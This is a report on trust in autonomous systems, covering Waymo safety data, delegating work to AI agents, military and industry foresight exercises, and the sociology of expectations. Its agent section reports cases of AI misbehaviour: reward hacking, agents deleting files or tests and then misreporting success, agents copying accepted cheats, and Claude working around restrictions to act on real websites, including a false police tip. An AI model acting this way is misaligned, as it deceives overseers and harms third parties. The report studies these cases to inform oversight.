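Injuries are lower partly because robotaxis often travel empty. Teoh and colleagues counted 64 Waymo cars in crashes, and 31 of them had nobody inside. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, because Waymo's cars also had 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and airbags can open in an empty Waymo too.

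The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues point out that crashing less often than the average driver does not by itself make a driverless car safe. A sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot easily calculate their crash rate.

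The results also do not cover motorways or places with much snow, and they apply only to Waymo. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), other companies do not publish how far their cars drive without a person at the wheel, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and people have. This lets it include every company that reports crashes, but it does not show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do.

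### What the records cannot yet show about deaths

Waymo's total mileage is now close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if the cars have had no deaths and have used the same software throughout. Waymo combines results from many versions of its software because each version alone has too few miles. It does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes, and it says it has not yet driven far enough to detect a difference in them.

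Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of Waymo driving they studied. Human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance in the same areas. Even if Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would have had about a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes.

The large fall in serious injuries is better evidence, since many deaths result from the same kinds of crash. Waymo's cars are also designed to keep to the speed limit, and they cannot drive drunk. But the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may differ between automated cars and human drivers. For example, a rare software fault could make a car fail to brake at high speed and kill someone without first causing a series of lesser injuries.

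By a rough calculation, researchers may be close to an answer. If the human rate that Teoh and colleagues used applied to all 271.3 million miles, average drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes. Waymo's count would have to be no more than one to be a statistically significant improvement.

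## Deciding how much unsupervised work to give an AI agent

Waymo's crash record is informative because its cars do much the same job every day, but an AI agent may never get the same job twice. Suppose the platform's owner wants an agent to turn the drone's weld reports into repair plans. The agent would look up drawings, choose a repair method, order steel and book helicopter seats for the welders. The owner has to decide how much of this the agent may do before a person checks it.

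### Why an agent is harder to assess than a car

A robotaxi company can name the cities and weather its cars are meant for and test them in those conditions. An agent with open-ended tasks has no such defined set of conditions. It may plan a weld repair one day and the next day have to use a supplier's website that its developers have never seen.

Evaluators also get few chances to watch an agent repeat a task. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, runs each agent six times on each of its tasks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Even if the agent succeeds all six times, it could still fail that task up to 39% of the time, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. METR gets firmer results by pooling many tasks, but the owner then has an average over jobs that may not resemble repair planning.

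New versions also arrive quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. An owner who spent those months checking Opus 4.5's repair plans would have had a useful record of a model that was no longer the latest.

### What a time horizon measures

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The agent's time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

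The time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a person who is new to the project. People often mistake it for how long an agent can run unattended, but agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Someone who knows the project may also be much faster than a newcomer. Planning a repair might take a newly hired contractor a day, but an engineer who has maintained the platform for ten years might do it in an hour.

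In November 2026, METR put the time horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

These estimates are rough at the upper end. METR's earlier figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that timing people on long tasks is expensive. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction,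 though it would hardly affect the doubling time. With an error of that size, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

### When delegation pays

An agent with a 27-hour time horizon fails about half of 27-hour tasks, so the time horizon is useful for comparing models but not as a standard for trust. The reliability an owner needs depends on how serious a failure would be.

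The philosopher Toby Ord offered a simple way to estimate success on shorter tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Ord's model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each successive hour of a task, measured in human time. Success then declines like a radioactive substance, halving with every additional time horizon. For a 27-hour horizon and a task of t hours:

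chance of success = 2^(−t/27)

Suppose a good repair plan is worth 100 to the owner and a bad one costs 1,000, because the wrong steel arrives by helicopter and the welders go home. If p is the chance of success, delegation pays on average when

100p − 1,000(1 − p) > 0

which requires p to be above 1,000/1,100, or about 91%. In Ord's model, the agent reaches that level only on tasks of up to about 3.7 hours. If a bad plan costs 10,000, perhaps because a faulty repair stops production, the agent must succeed more than 99% of the time. The limit is then about 23 minutes.

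| Task length for a skilled person | Chance of success | Average gain if failure costs 1,000 | Average gain if failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.4% | 93 | 35 |
| 1 hour | 97.5% | 72 | −156 |
| 4 hours | 90.2% | −7 | −886 |
| 8 hours | 81.4% | −104 | −1,775 |
| 27 hours | 50% | −450 | −4,950 |

The costs here are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody checks the plan. Suppose an engineer reviews every plan at a cost of 10 and catches nine out of ten bad ones before they do harm. A failure then costs 100 on average instead of 1,000. The agent needs to succeed only 55% of the time, and the limit rises from 3.7 hours to about 23. An owner might therefore gain more from making plans easy to check than from waiting for a better model.

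### How reliable agents are on shorter tasks

METR's figures suggest that Ord's model overestimates the length of task an agent can complete reliably. The model implies that an agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. The model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. The gap was wider for Opus 4.6, for which METR first estimated a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour.

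If the reliability of a model with a 27-hour horizon fell with task length in the way GPT-5's did, METR's type of curve would lower the 3.7-hour limit to about 1.6 hours and the 23-minute limit to about 6 minutes. Even these numbers are extrapolations. METR doesn't publish a 99% time horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

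Splitting a job into smaller pieces may not make each piece much safer to delegate either, at least when the pieces would take a person between two and 30 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than those taking two minutes.

The kind of task may matter more than its length. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the 90-minute to three-hour tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who could tell these groups apart could safely delegate some two-hour jobs to an agent with a two-hour horizon. Retrying the jobs it always fails would not help.

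Real work also seems harder for agents than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and can usually be scored by a computer. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would be expected to complete about 93% of three-hour tasks. In Ord's model, a 46% success rate corresponds to a horizon of only 2.7 hours, which would cut the owner's limit from 3.7 hours to 22 minutes. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one category but succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs.

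Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that charts based on time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. At 80% reliability, Naam's estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred those horizons from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone.

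Other tests of real work point the same way, however. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models also had to design new evaluations of AI in METR's November tests, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Repair planning includes both work that a computer can check, such as ordering the right grade of steel, and work that takes judgement, such as deciding whether a repair can wait until spring.

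### How often agents cheat

A time horizon measures an agent's competence but not its integrity. An agent may satisfy the check on its work without doing the work properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, the repair agent might mark a weld as "monitored" to clear it from the list of urgent repairs.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of how often AI models cheat. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

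| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Google's two models differ widely, so the developer's name alone is a poor guide to a model's integrity.

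Even a low rate of cheating matters when an agent does a lot of work. If repair planning offered the same temptations as Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent that cheated in 0.8% of runs would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs. An agent that cheated in 4.1% of runs would almost certainly cheat at least once.

Cheating rates measured on single agents may not hold for teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that were built on six leading models and could see one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% copied a cheat that had been accepted. Rejecting the cheat offered little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more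 likely to cheat on a new problem with no examples in view (70%, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record). If the owner used several repair agents, it would be wise to remove rejected plans from their shared files rather than only mark them as rejected.

Cheating also makes review less effective. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete. If misleading summaries cut the share of bad repair plans that the engineer catches from nine in ten to five in ten, the limit on delegation in the earlier calculation would fall from 23 hours to about six, even though the agent's plans were no worse.

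### Actions outside the task

Some agents have also acted outside their tests and affected strangers. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

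In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

Anthropic's response did not depend on knowing why Claude acted as it did. Without internet access, an agent can't submit anything to an outside website, whatever its priorities. But the restriction also makes the evaluations less like real use. The repair agent's owner would face the same trade-off, because an agent cut off from suppliers couldn't order anything. The owner could instead let the agent prepare orders that only a person can send.

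Nobody knows how common such incidents are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, and its software classified 43% of them as overeagerness and 17% as destructive actions. The complaints are unverified, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the sessions that went well.

Someone reading the logs could catch many of these actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its task and deceived someone about it. No agent in the collected incidents effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident.

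### How supervision changes with experience

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people supervise Claude Code, its coding agent. Users can approve each action themselves or have actions approved automatically. New users chose automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions of experience chose it in more than 40%. The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

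Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Someone who approves each action can refuse it beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt. The higher rate is therefore evidence of a different kind of oversight, but it doesn't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. The study also didn't randomly assign experience levels, and users with bad early results may have stopped using the agent.

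OpenAI's researchers also often run several agents at once on increasingly complex tasks, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026), while people set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Someone running five agents can't watch each one closely, so they have to rely more on checking results, which is harder when an agent misreports what it did.

The owner need not supervise every action equally. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions it studied among business customers were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the repair agent's work were similar, requiring a person's approval for those actions would interrupt about eight actions in every thousand. The owner would have to decide in advance which actions count as irreversible, because an agent that wrongly assumed an order could easily be cancelled would send it without asking.

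## How foresight exercises arrive at claims about trusted autonomy

Foresight exercises deal largely with machines that nobody has built yet, so their organisers have to rely on experts' judgement rather than tests. The credibility of the conclusions depends on which experts the organisers asked, what they asked and what they did with the answers. Organisers in the United States, Britain and Australia used very different methods and did not all mean the same thing by "trust".

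### The US Air Force's working groups

In June 2009 Air Force Secretary Michael Donley and the Air Force chief of staff, General Norton Schwartz, asked the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, to study technologies that could change warfare over the next 20 years. Dahm was an aerospace engineer on leave from the University of Michigan. His office finished the work in nine months and released *Technology Horizons* in May 2010.

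The office also reviewed the six earlier studies of this kind, which had involved between 25 and almost 500 people. It found no link between a study's impact and its length or number of participants. But studies with few researchers had generally failed, and panels on narrow topics had restricted the discussion.

Dahm set up and chaired four working groups. Three covered air, space and cyber operations, and the fourth considered effects that cross between these areas, such as a satellite fault that leaves aircraft unable to navigate. The members came from the Air Force's laboratory and commands, the intelligence agencies, universities, publicly funded research centres and defence companies such as Lockheed Martin and Raytheon. Several people sat in more than one group, so 34 people filled the 50 places. The office also visited operational commands and drew on nearly 200 reports and technical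 papers.

The groups did not vote or seek consensus. Members gave only their personal opinions, because Air Force lawyers had advised on how to keep the groups exempt from the stricter federal rules for formal advisory committees. The U.S. Air Force thought this an advantage, because seeking consensus might have produced "largely predictable views". The approach may well have protected unusual ideas, but it left Dahm's office to choose among them, and a reader cannot tell how many of the 34 would have supported a particular finding.

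### The 10+10 process

The office organised its work around what it called the "10+10 Technology-to-Capability process". It has four steps, which might run like this for autonomous aircraft:

1. Estimate what engineers could have ready by 2020. For example, software that lets several drones divide up a task might advance from the laboratory to a convincing prototype.
2. Work out what the Air Force could have in service by 2030 with that technology. A group of cheap drones might share the jobs of finding a target, jamming its radar and attacking it, so that losing one drone would not end the mission.
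3. Imagine what adversaries could have by 2030 and what would counter it, then work back to the technology that the counter would require by 2020. If an adversary sent out highly autonomous drones without certifying them, the Air Force might need a way to certify equally autonomous drones of its own.
4. Work back from 2020 to the research that has to be under way in 2010, such as research on how to verify software that adapts.

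The steps are ten years long because the Air Force usually needs about that long to turn a proven prototype into equipment in service. Dahm's office therefore had to project the technology only to 2020, and it judged that a 20-year projection would have been far more than twice as uncertain. But it still had to guess about 2030, including what adversaries would have built by then. The office thought it impossible to project computer networks even ten years ahead, so it used two five-year steps for cyber operations.

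The process produced a list of 30 capabilities that the Air Force might want, from cargo airships to computer networks that keep working after hackers get in. The office dropped a candidate if its technology could not be ready by 2020, an adversary could easily counter it, or it would create unacceptable weaknesses. It then looked for technologies common to many of the capabilities and narrowed 110 technology areas to 27. Seven of those concern autonomous or adaptive systems.

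Choosing technologies this way favours broad headings. "Autonomous systems" covers far more than "chip-scale atomic clocks", another of the 27, so it is almost certain to support more capabilities. The U.S. Air Force said it had avoided headings as broad as "material science" because they would not help anyone choose what to fund, but "autonomous systems" is not obviously much narrower.

### Trust as something to certify

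The study's main finding was that the Air Force could use autonomous systems in nearly all its work. Much of the attraction was financial, because people cost the service far more than fuel or maintenance, yet little of its research had been aimed at needing fewer of them. Autonomous systems could also act faster than an enemy who had to wait for human decisions.

A U.S. Air Force study said that engineers already knew how to build machines with much more autonomy than anyone could certify. An adaptive machine can meet far more situations than testers could ever try, so the study called for new methods of verification and validation. It described the lack of "certifiable trust" as the greatest technical barrier to using such machines. Trust in this sense is close to what this report calls assurance, and a drone could have it even if its operator refused to switch the drone on.

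The study also warned that adversaries might be willing to use highly autonomous weapons without certifying them, and so gain an advantage over a more careful air force. This is plausible, but if nobody can verify such a weapon, the adversary cannot either, and it may fail in battle or attack its own side. The warning therefore applies mainly to adversaries who can tolerate such failures, or whose weapons happen to work well anyway. The study called for better certification methods rather than for the Air Force to skip certification too, and it predicted that people would keep control of decisions to strike "for the foreseeable future".

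To encourage the research, the study proposed four "grand challenges". One was to demonstrate trusted decision-making software by 2017 in a simulated air operations centre, where staff plan and direct missions. The software would take over some of the planning and logistics and cope with corrupted data, and its decisions would be compared with those of human operators.

The study was less consistent about how long it would take to develop reliable verification methods. It called it reasonable to expect them within the next decade, but elsewhere warned that researchers might need most of a decade or more just to understand the underlying principles. A demonstration in 2017 fits the first estimate better.

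### A forecast under another name

The U.S. Air Force called *Technology Horizons* a "rational assessment" of what was technically achievable and insisted that it was neither a prediction nor a forecast. It said it avoided forecasts because they usually overestimate the pace of progress and because they miss small events that turn out to be decisive.

The term "assessment" fits the parts of the study that recommend research. But Donley and Schwartz had asked for a ten-year technology forecast followed by a ten-year forecast of military capabilities, and in their letter they called the 10+10 process a method of forecasting. The study also makes some flat predictions, such as that by 2030 machines will have improved so much that people will be the weakest part of many systems. Readers can reasonably judge that statement as a claim about 2030, even if it is called an assessment.

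### The Lloyd's Register Foundation's workshop

The Lloyd's Register Foundation commissioned its own review to find out how robots could improve safety and where its grants could do something other funders were not already doing. Five principal authors from universities, robotics companies and the UK Atomic Energy Authority met in January 2016 to plan the report. A wider panel met in London for two days that March.

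The 28 listed members were the five authors, nine people from Lloyd's Register or the Foundation, and 14 others. The group included engineers, business people, the sociologist Judy Wajcman, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, a technology lawyer and a designer. Anyone could also comment through an online consultation, and the report acknowledges 36 people who did.

The report combines all this into a single text, without separating the panel's views from those of the public or explaining how disagreements were settled. Its structure was planned before the panel met, which probably helped in covering a large subject in two days but may also have made it harder for the panel to say that the report should be about something else.

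The review ended with timelines for the next 15 years, divided into five-year periods, and a table of nine priorities. The timelines include no probabilities, and the Lloyd's Register Foundation does not explain how the period for each development was chosen.

Several priorities concern assurance. One is how to certify a machine that keeps learning, since what it learns later might undermine the properties its inspectors checked. Engineers could switch off learning permanently before the inspection, but then the machine could not improve with experience. The review also warned designers not to count on a person taking over in an emergency. It may sometimes be safer for a machine to pause, or even continue with an imperfect plan, than to suddenly hand control to someone who has not been following events.

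### Trust as public consent

The Lloyd's Register Foundation argued that society would get the safety benefits of robots only if the public consented to their use. Most people cannot judge such complicated machines for themselves, so the review suggested independent intermediaries who would provide evidence that the machines were safe, set limits on their use and reassure people. On the oil platform, an inspection body might examine the drone's test results and answer the crew's questions.

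The Foundation owns Lloyd's Register Group, which sells independent assurance, so the review recommended something much like the company's own business. That doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and the review said openly that it concentrated on assurance because the Foundation could add most there. It also called for research on machines that certify themselves during normal operation, which it expected to disrupt the assurance industry.

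Its evidence about public attitudes was thinner. It took people's habit of treating robots as pets or companions as a sign that public trust was possible. But somebody can be fond of a robot vacuum cleaner, which puts very little at risk, without being willing to let a robot drive their children to school.

Reassuring people can also conflict with giving them evidence. The review's aims included both allaying public fears and giving clear messages about risks and about what robots cannot do. An inspection body that saw its job as calming the crew might hesitate to tell them that the drone had missed cracks in its latest test. The crew would then trust the drone more readily but with less reason.

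### Australian scenarios for the unpredicted

In May 2016, the Defence Science and Technology (DST) Group, the research arm of Australia's defence department, held its *Invitational Symposium on Trusted Autonomous Systems* in the Barossa Valley, South Australia. The theme was "Surviving the Unpredicted". In the welcoming address, DST Group (2016) gave the example of a Hyundai competition for autonomous cars that organisers had called off because of bad weather.

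In the conference talk *Scenarios for Trusted Autonomous Systems*, Pincombe defined autonomy as the ability to operate in conditions that nobody can predict. By that definition, planners need to know how a machine would cope with futures they have not foreseen, so a list of predicted futures is little help. Pincombe therefore distinguished predictive scenarios from preparatory ones.

A predictive scenario describes a situation that planners expect and prepare a solution for. The owner of the inspection drone might expect a hurricane to bend the platform's north walkway, so they train the software on pictures of bent walkways. If the storm causes different damage, the training may be of little use. The problem is worse in war, because enemies change their behaviour to make predictions wrong.

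Preparatory scenarios start from the uncertainties that matter most. For the drone these might be wind, visibility, the amount of wreckage and the quality of the radio link. Each uncertainty is one dimension of a space of possible futures, and planners pick scenarios from different parts of it. One might combine light wind with a dead radio link, another strong wind with thick fog. Pincombe's example of success was the oil company Shell, whose scenarios before the oil shock of the 1970s prepared it for a supply shortage without predicting an embargo.

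Planners can then ask how much of the space a machine would succeed in at an acceptable risk. If one drone can finish its inspection in winds up to 12 metres a second and another in winds up to 18, the second covers more of the space, if it does as well in fog and with a poor radio link. Pincombe also distinguished robust options, which can deal with all the scenarios, from "plastic" ones, which can adapt to them. A robust drone might fly the same route in any wind within its range, while a plastic one might split the inspection into shorter flights.

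The range of each variable matters too. Pincombe illustrated this with Tanunda, a town in the Barossa Valley where recorded May temperatures range from −2.1°C to 28.9°C. A machine built for that range would have been safe in every recorded May there, but temperatures elsewhere in Australia have reached −23°C and 50.7°C.

### How the Australians looked for critical variables

Pincombe described a process for finding the important variables that is much like a Delphi survey. The questions start open-ended and become more numerical, and the rounds continue until the group agrees, usually after at least three.

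DST Group had already used the process to find variables that would shape future land warfare for the Australian Army. It consulted 93 military experts from all parts of the army and 25 staff-college students. Pincombe stressed that the results depend heavily on the choice of experts, and reported that some eight-year-old boys polled on the same subject had favoured giant flying androids that dispensed poison gas.

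These 93 people were experts on land warfare, and their answers are not evidence about trusted autonomous systems. DST Group was still working out the variables for autonomous systems in disaster relief when Pincombe spoke, so the talk included a method and an earlier use of it, but no finding yet about which uncertainties matter most for trusted autonomy.

Pincombe also had doubts about relying on group opinion. One slide, headed "Wisdom of the crowds?", showed a chess game that Magnus Carlsen won against the public, who voted on moves that three leading players had suggested. Despite the expert suggestions, only Carlsen had a coherent plan. A list of variables chosen through several rounds of voting could also lack coherence if nobody considers how the variables fit together.

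The talk said little about trust. Another speaker, Smith (2016), asked in *Trusted Human-Synthetic Automomy Partnership* what makes people trust autonomous systems "appropriately as partners", an idea close to calibrated trust. Smith wanted people to remain in charge and admitted that researchers did not yet know how to make such partnerships work in real situations.

### The three exercises compared

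| | U.S. Air Force | Lloyd’s Register Foundation | Pincombe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | The heads of the Air Force | The Foundation itself | DST Group, for defence planning |
| Who took part | 34 people in four working groups, plus visits and briefings | 28 panel members and 36 named respondents | 93 military experts and 25 students, in the earlier study of land warfare |
| Procedure | Project forward 10+10 years, then work back from adversaries' capabilities | Authors' plan, two-day workshop and open consultation | Anonymous rounds to find critical variables |
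| Treatment of disagreement | No attempt at consensus; the chief scientist's office chose | Authors merged the views into one text | Repeated rounds, aiming for consensus |
| Result | 30 possible capabilities, 27 key technology areas and four challenges | Timelines and nine priorities | A way to build preparatory scenarios; variables for disaster relief unfinished |
| Meaning of trust | Evidence good enough for certification | Public consent, supported by independent intermediaries | Appropriate trust between people and machines, in Smith's talk |

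A machine could meet some of these standards of trust and fail others. Suppose a regulator has certified the inspection drone for dry steel and the crew are happy to have it aboard, but an engineer accepts its findings on wet steel without looking at the photographs. The drone would meet the Air Force's and the Foundation's standards, but the engineer would not have the partnership with it that Smith wanted.

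### Who was not asked

Each exercise's findings seem to have depended partly on who took part. Working groups drawn mostly from laboratories, military commands and defence companies concluded that trust was mainly a problem of verification. A panel that included a sociologist and an ethicist paid more attention to public consent. Three cases are too few to prove that membership caused the difference, and the commissioners also asked different questions. Even so, neither conclusion can safely be taken as the view of experts in general.

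None of the exercises gave much of a role to people who must live with an autonomous system without choosing or controlling it. The Foundation's panel included nobody listed as representing a trade union, a consumer group or the workers robots would join or replace. An offshore worker could have answered the online consultation, but would have had to hear about it and find the time.

The Lloyd's Register Foundation partly recognised the problem. It asked for a public dialogue about the benefits and risks of robots, and for more work on how attitudes differ between countries. Those would be sensible next steps, but they could not correct priorities that were already written.

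For the U.S. Air Force, the more pressing risk was that scientists would propose things airmen could not use. It used the visits to operational commands to reduce this risk. The visits included people who would operate autonomous systems, but not civilians who might be near them in a war.

Pincombe thought it very important to represent every group with a stake in the result, which is a demanding standard for disaster relief. Soldiers would know how drones might deliver water after a flood, but perhaps only the town's residents would mention that they associate drones with air strikes. If the organisers consulted only the armed forces, the residents would have no say, even though anonymous rounds would give every soldier an equal voice.

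### Variables that nobody named

An exercise can also fail because all the participants overlook the same thing. Pincombe opened with the example of HMS *Glorious*, a British aircraft carrier that German warships sank off Norway on 8 June 1940. Analysis of enemy radio traffic had pointed to German ships at sea, but the British ignored it. The carrier had no aircraft on patrol and no lookout in the crow's nest. As Pincombe put it, people often have enough information but "aren't asking the right questions".

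Preparatory scenarios alone do not solve this problem. Suppose engineers test the drone against every combination of wind, visibility, wreckage and radio quality. If gulls have nested on the platform since the crew left and attack the drone, it may crash even in the mildest conditions tested. A thousand more scenarios that vary the same four factors would not reveal this danger.

Pincombe acknowledged this. Experts name variables that have mattered before, so the method, like a statistical trend, is reliable only within the range of the data behind it. Pincombe wondered whether an autonomous system could find the missing variables, perhaps by trying to produce shocks that make a plan fail, but the talk left the question open. Such a program would need a model of the platform to attack, and it could not find a variable, such as the gulls, that its programmers had left out of that model.

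A more modest remedy is to keep looking for evidence that a plan is wrong. Pincombe expected a colleague to recommend this, along with using most resources to protect against unacceptable outcomes and risking only what one can bear to lose on new opportunities. The drone's owner, for example, could keep a helicopter on call for the first few storms and investigate every flight that ends early, even if it ends safely.

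The other exercises had their own ways to guard against surprise. Dahm's cross-domain group looked for side effects that specialists in one field might miss, and the 10+10 process made its users imagine an adversary with different ideas about how to fight. But ten of the 11 people in the cross-domain group also sat in one of the other groups, so it was better placed to combine existing knowledge than to add to it. The Lloyd's Register Foundation accepted that robots would have unintended consequences. It proposed watching for them in "living laboratories", such as a hospital or airport full of robots, which might well have revealed the gulls.

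### Judgement presented as analysis

The diagrams and tables in foresight reports can make opinions look like measurements. *Technology Horizons* has a grid that matches its 30 capabilities with 12 core functions of the Air Force, such as air superiority and rescuing personnel. A tick means a capability could significantly help with at least some part of a function. Somebody had to decide what counted as significant in each of the 360 boxes, and a different group might have ticked different ones. The Foundation's timelines have a similar problem, since placing a development at "5–10 years" makes the estimate look calculated.

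The U.S. Air Force was open about its reliance on judgement. It described its process as at least as much qualitative as quantitative, said it lacked the means for a full numerical assessment, and doubted that anyone could reduce this kind of forecasting to an algorithm. It nevertheless called its judgements "objective", which is hard to accept when the working groups left no record of who disagreed and why.

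A Delphi-like survey leaves a record of how many experts hold each view and how many change their minds, but these counts cannot show that the experts are right.

DST Group tried to make the reasoning easier to check. In *Trusted Autonomy*, Wheeler reported on its five-year programme with the University of South Australia to develop a foresight method for autonomous systems. The method included a model for assessing autonomy that was meant to be systematic and "auditable". An auditor can find that a conclusion depends on one doubtful score, but can't provide a better score if nobody knows what the technology will do.

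Some of the exercises' claims depend much less on their procedures than others. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the Air Force's claim that testers cannot try every state of a highly adaptive machine, and the claim would be just as sound if one person had worked it out alone. The claim that adversaries might not wait for certification depends on judgements about particular governments. The Foundation's decision to place a robot in one five-year period instead of the next depended almost entirely on who took part.

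## How foresight reports affect research funding and views of the public

A foresight report can affect the future it describes. If a funder reads that inspection robots are ten years away and pays for research as a result, the robots may arrive sooner. Sociologists have studied how such expectations attract money and people. It is harder to show that *Technology Horizons* or the Lloyd's Register Foundation's 2016 review had this effect, because both recommended work that some researchers were already doing.

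### How a promise becomes a requirement

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about future technology affect what people do now. *Promises, promises, promises* (Nerlich, 2017) explains that researchers in this field use "promise" in an unusual sense, to mean the potential that people see in a technology, whether or not anyone has undertaken to deliver it. For instance, David Keith stated that geoengineering would be cheap and technically easy, and the British researcher Jack Stilgoe described this statement as a promise. Keith replied that he was not sure what promise he was supposed to be making.

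The central claim of *Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) is that people turn promises into requirements. Van Lente studied a research project at the company AKZO, the growth of membrane technology and the international race to develop high-definition television. At AKZO, expectations shaped the research agenda and protected the project.

In *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, Borup and Konrad (2004) describe a cycle that starts with a vague picture of a possible world. People who find the picture convincing work out what the technology would have to do, then set up a funded project to make it do that. The results lead to new promises and new requirements. After several rounds, the technology may or may not come closer to the original promise.

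Suppose a manager suggests that drones could replace the helicopters a company uses to inspect its platforms after hurricanes. Engineers work out that the drones would have to fly in winds of 18 metres a second and find cracks in wet steel, and the company pays for a three-year project to meet those requirements. By the second year, four engineers depend on the project for their jobs and the company has let its helicopter contract lapse. Nobody has shown that the drones can do the inspections, but anyone who doubts that they will work must now also say what should happen to the engineers and how the company will inspect its platforms.

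Brown and Michael (2003) write in *A Sociology of Expectations* that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, because it has no proven value yet to keep investors interested. But expectations can collapse. Borup and Konrad describe cycles of hype and disappointment, after which the same hopes may return, sometimes in a different form. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) write in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that hopes return partly because people explain past disappointments in ways that make them less of a threat to new expectations.

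This theory is easy to confirm by mistake, since any money that follows a report can look like the result of its promises. The evidence of influence is stronger if a funder names the report as a reason, or if researchers changed direction after reading it. Even then, the funder may have heard the same idea elsewhere. *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* (2012) stresses that formal foresight is only one source of expectations about technology, many of which circulate informally.

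### The Air Force's research budget

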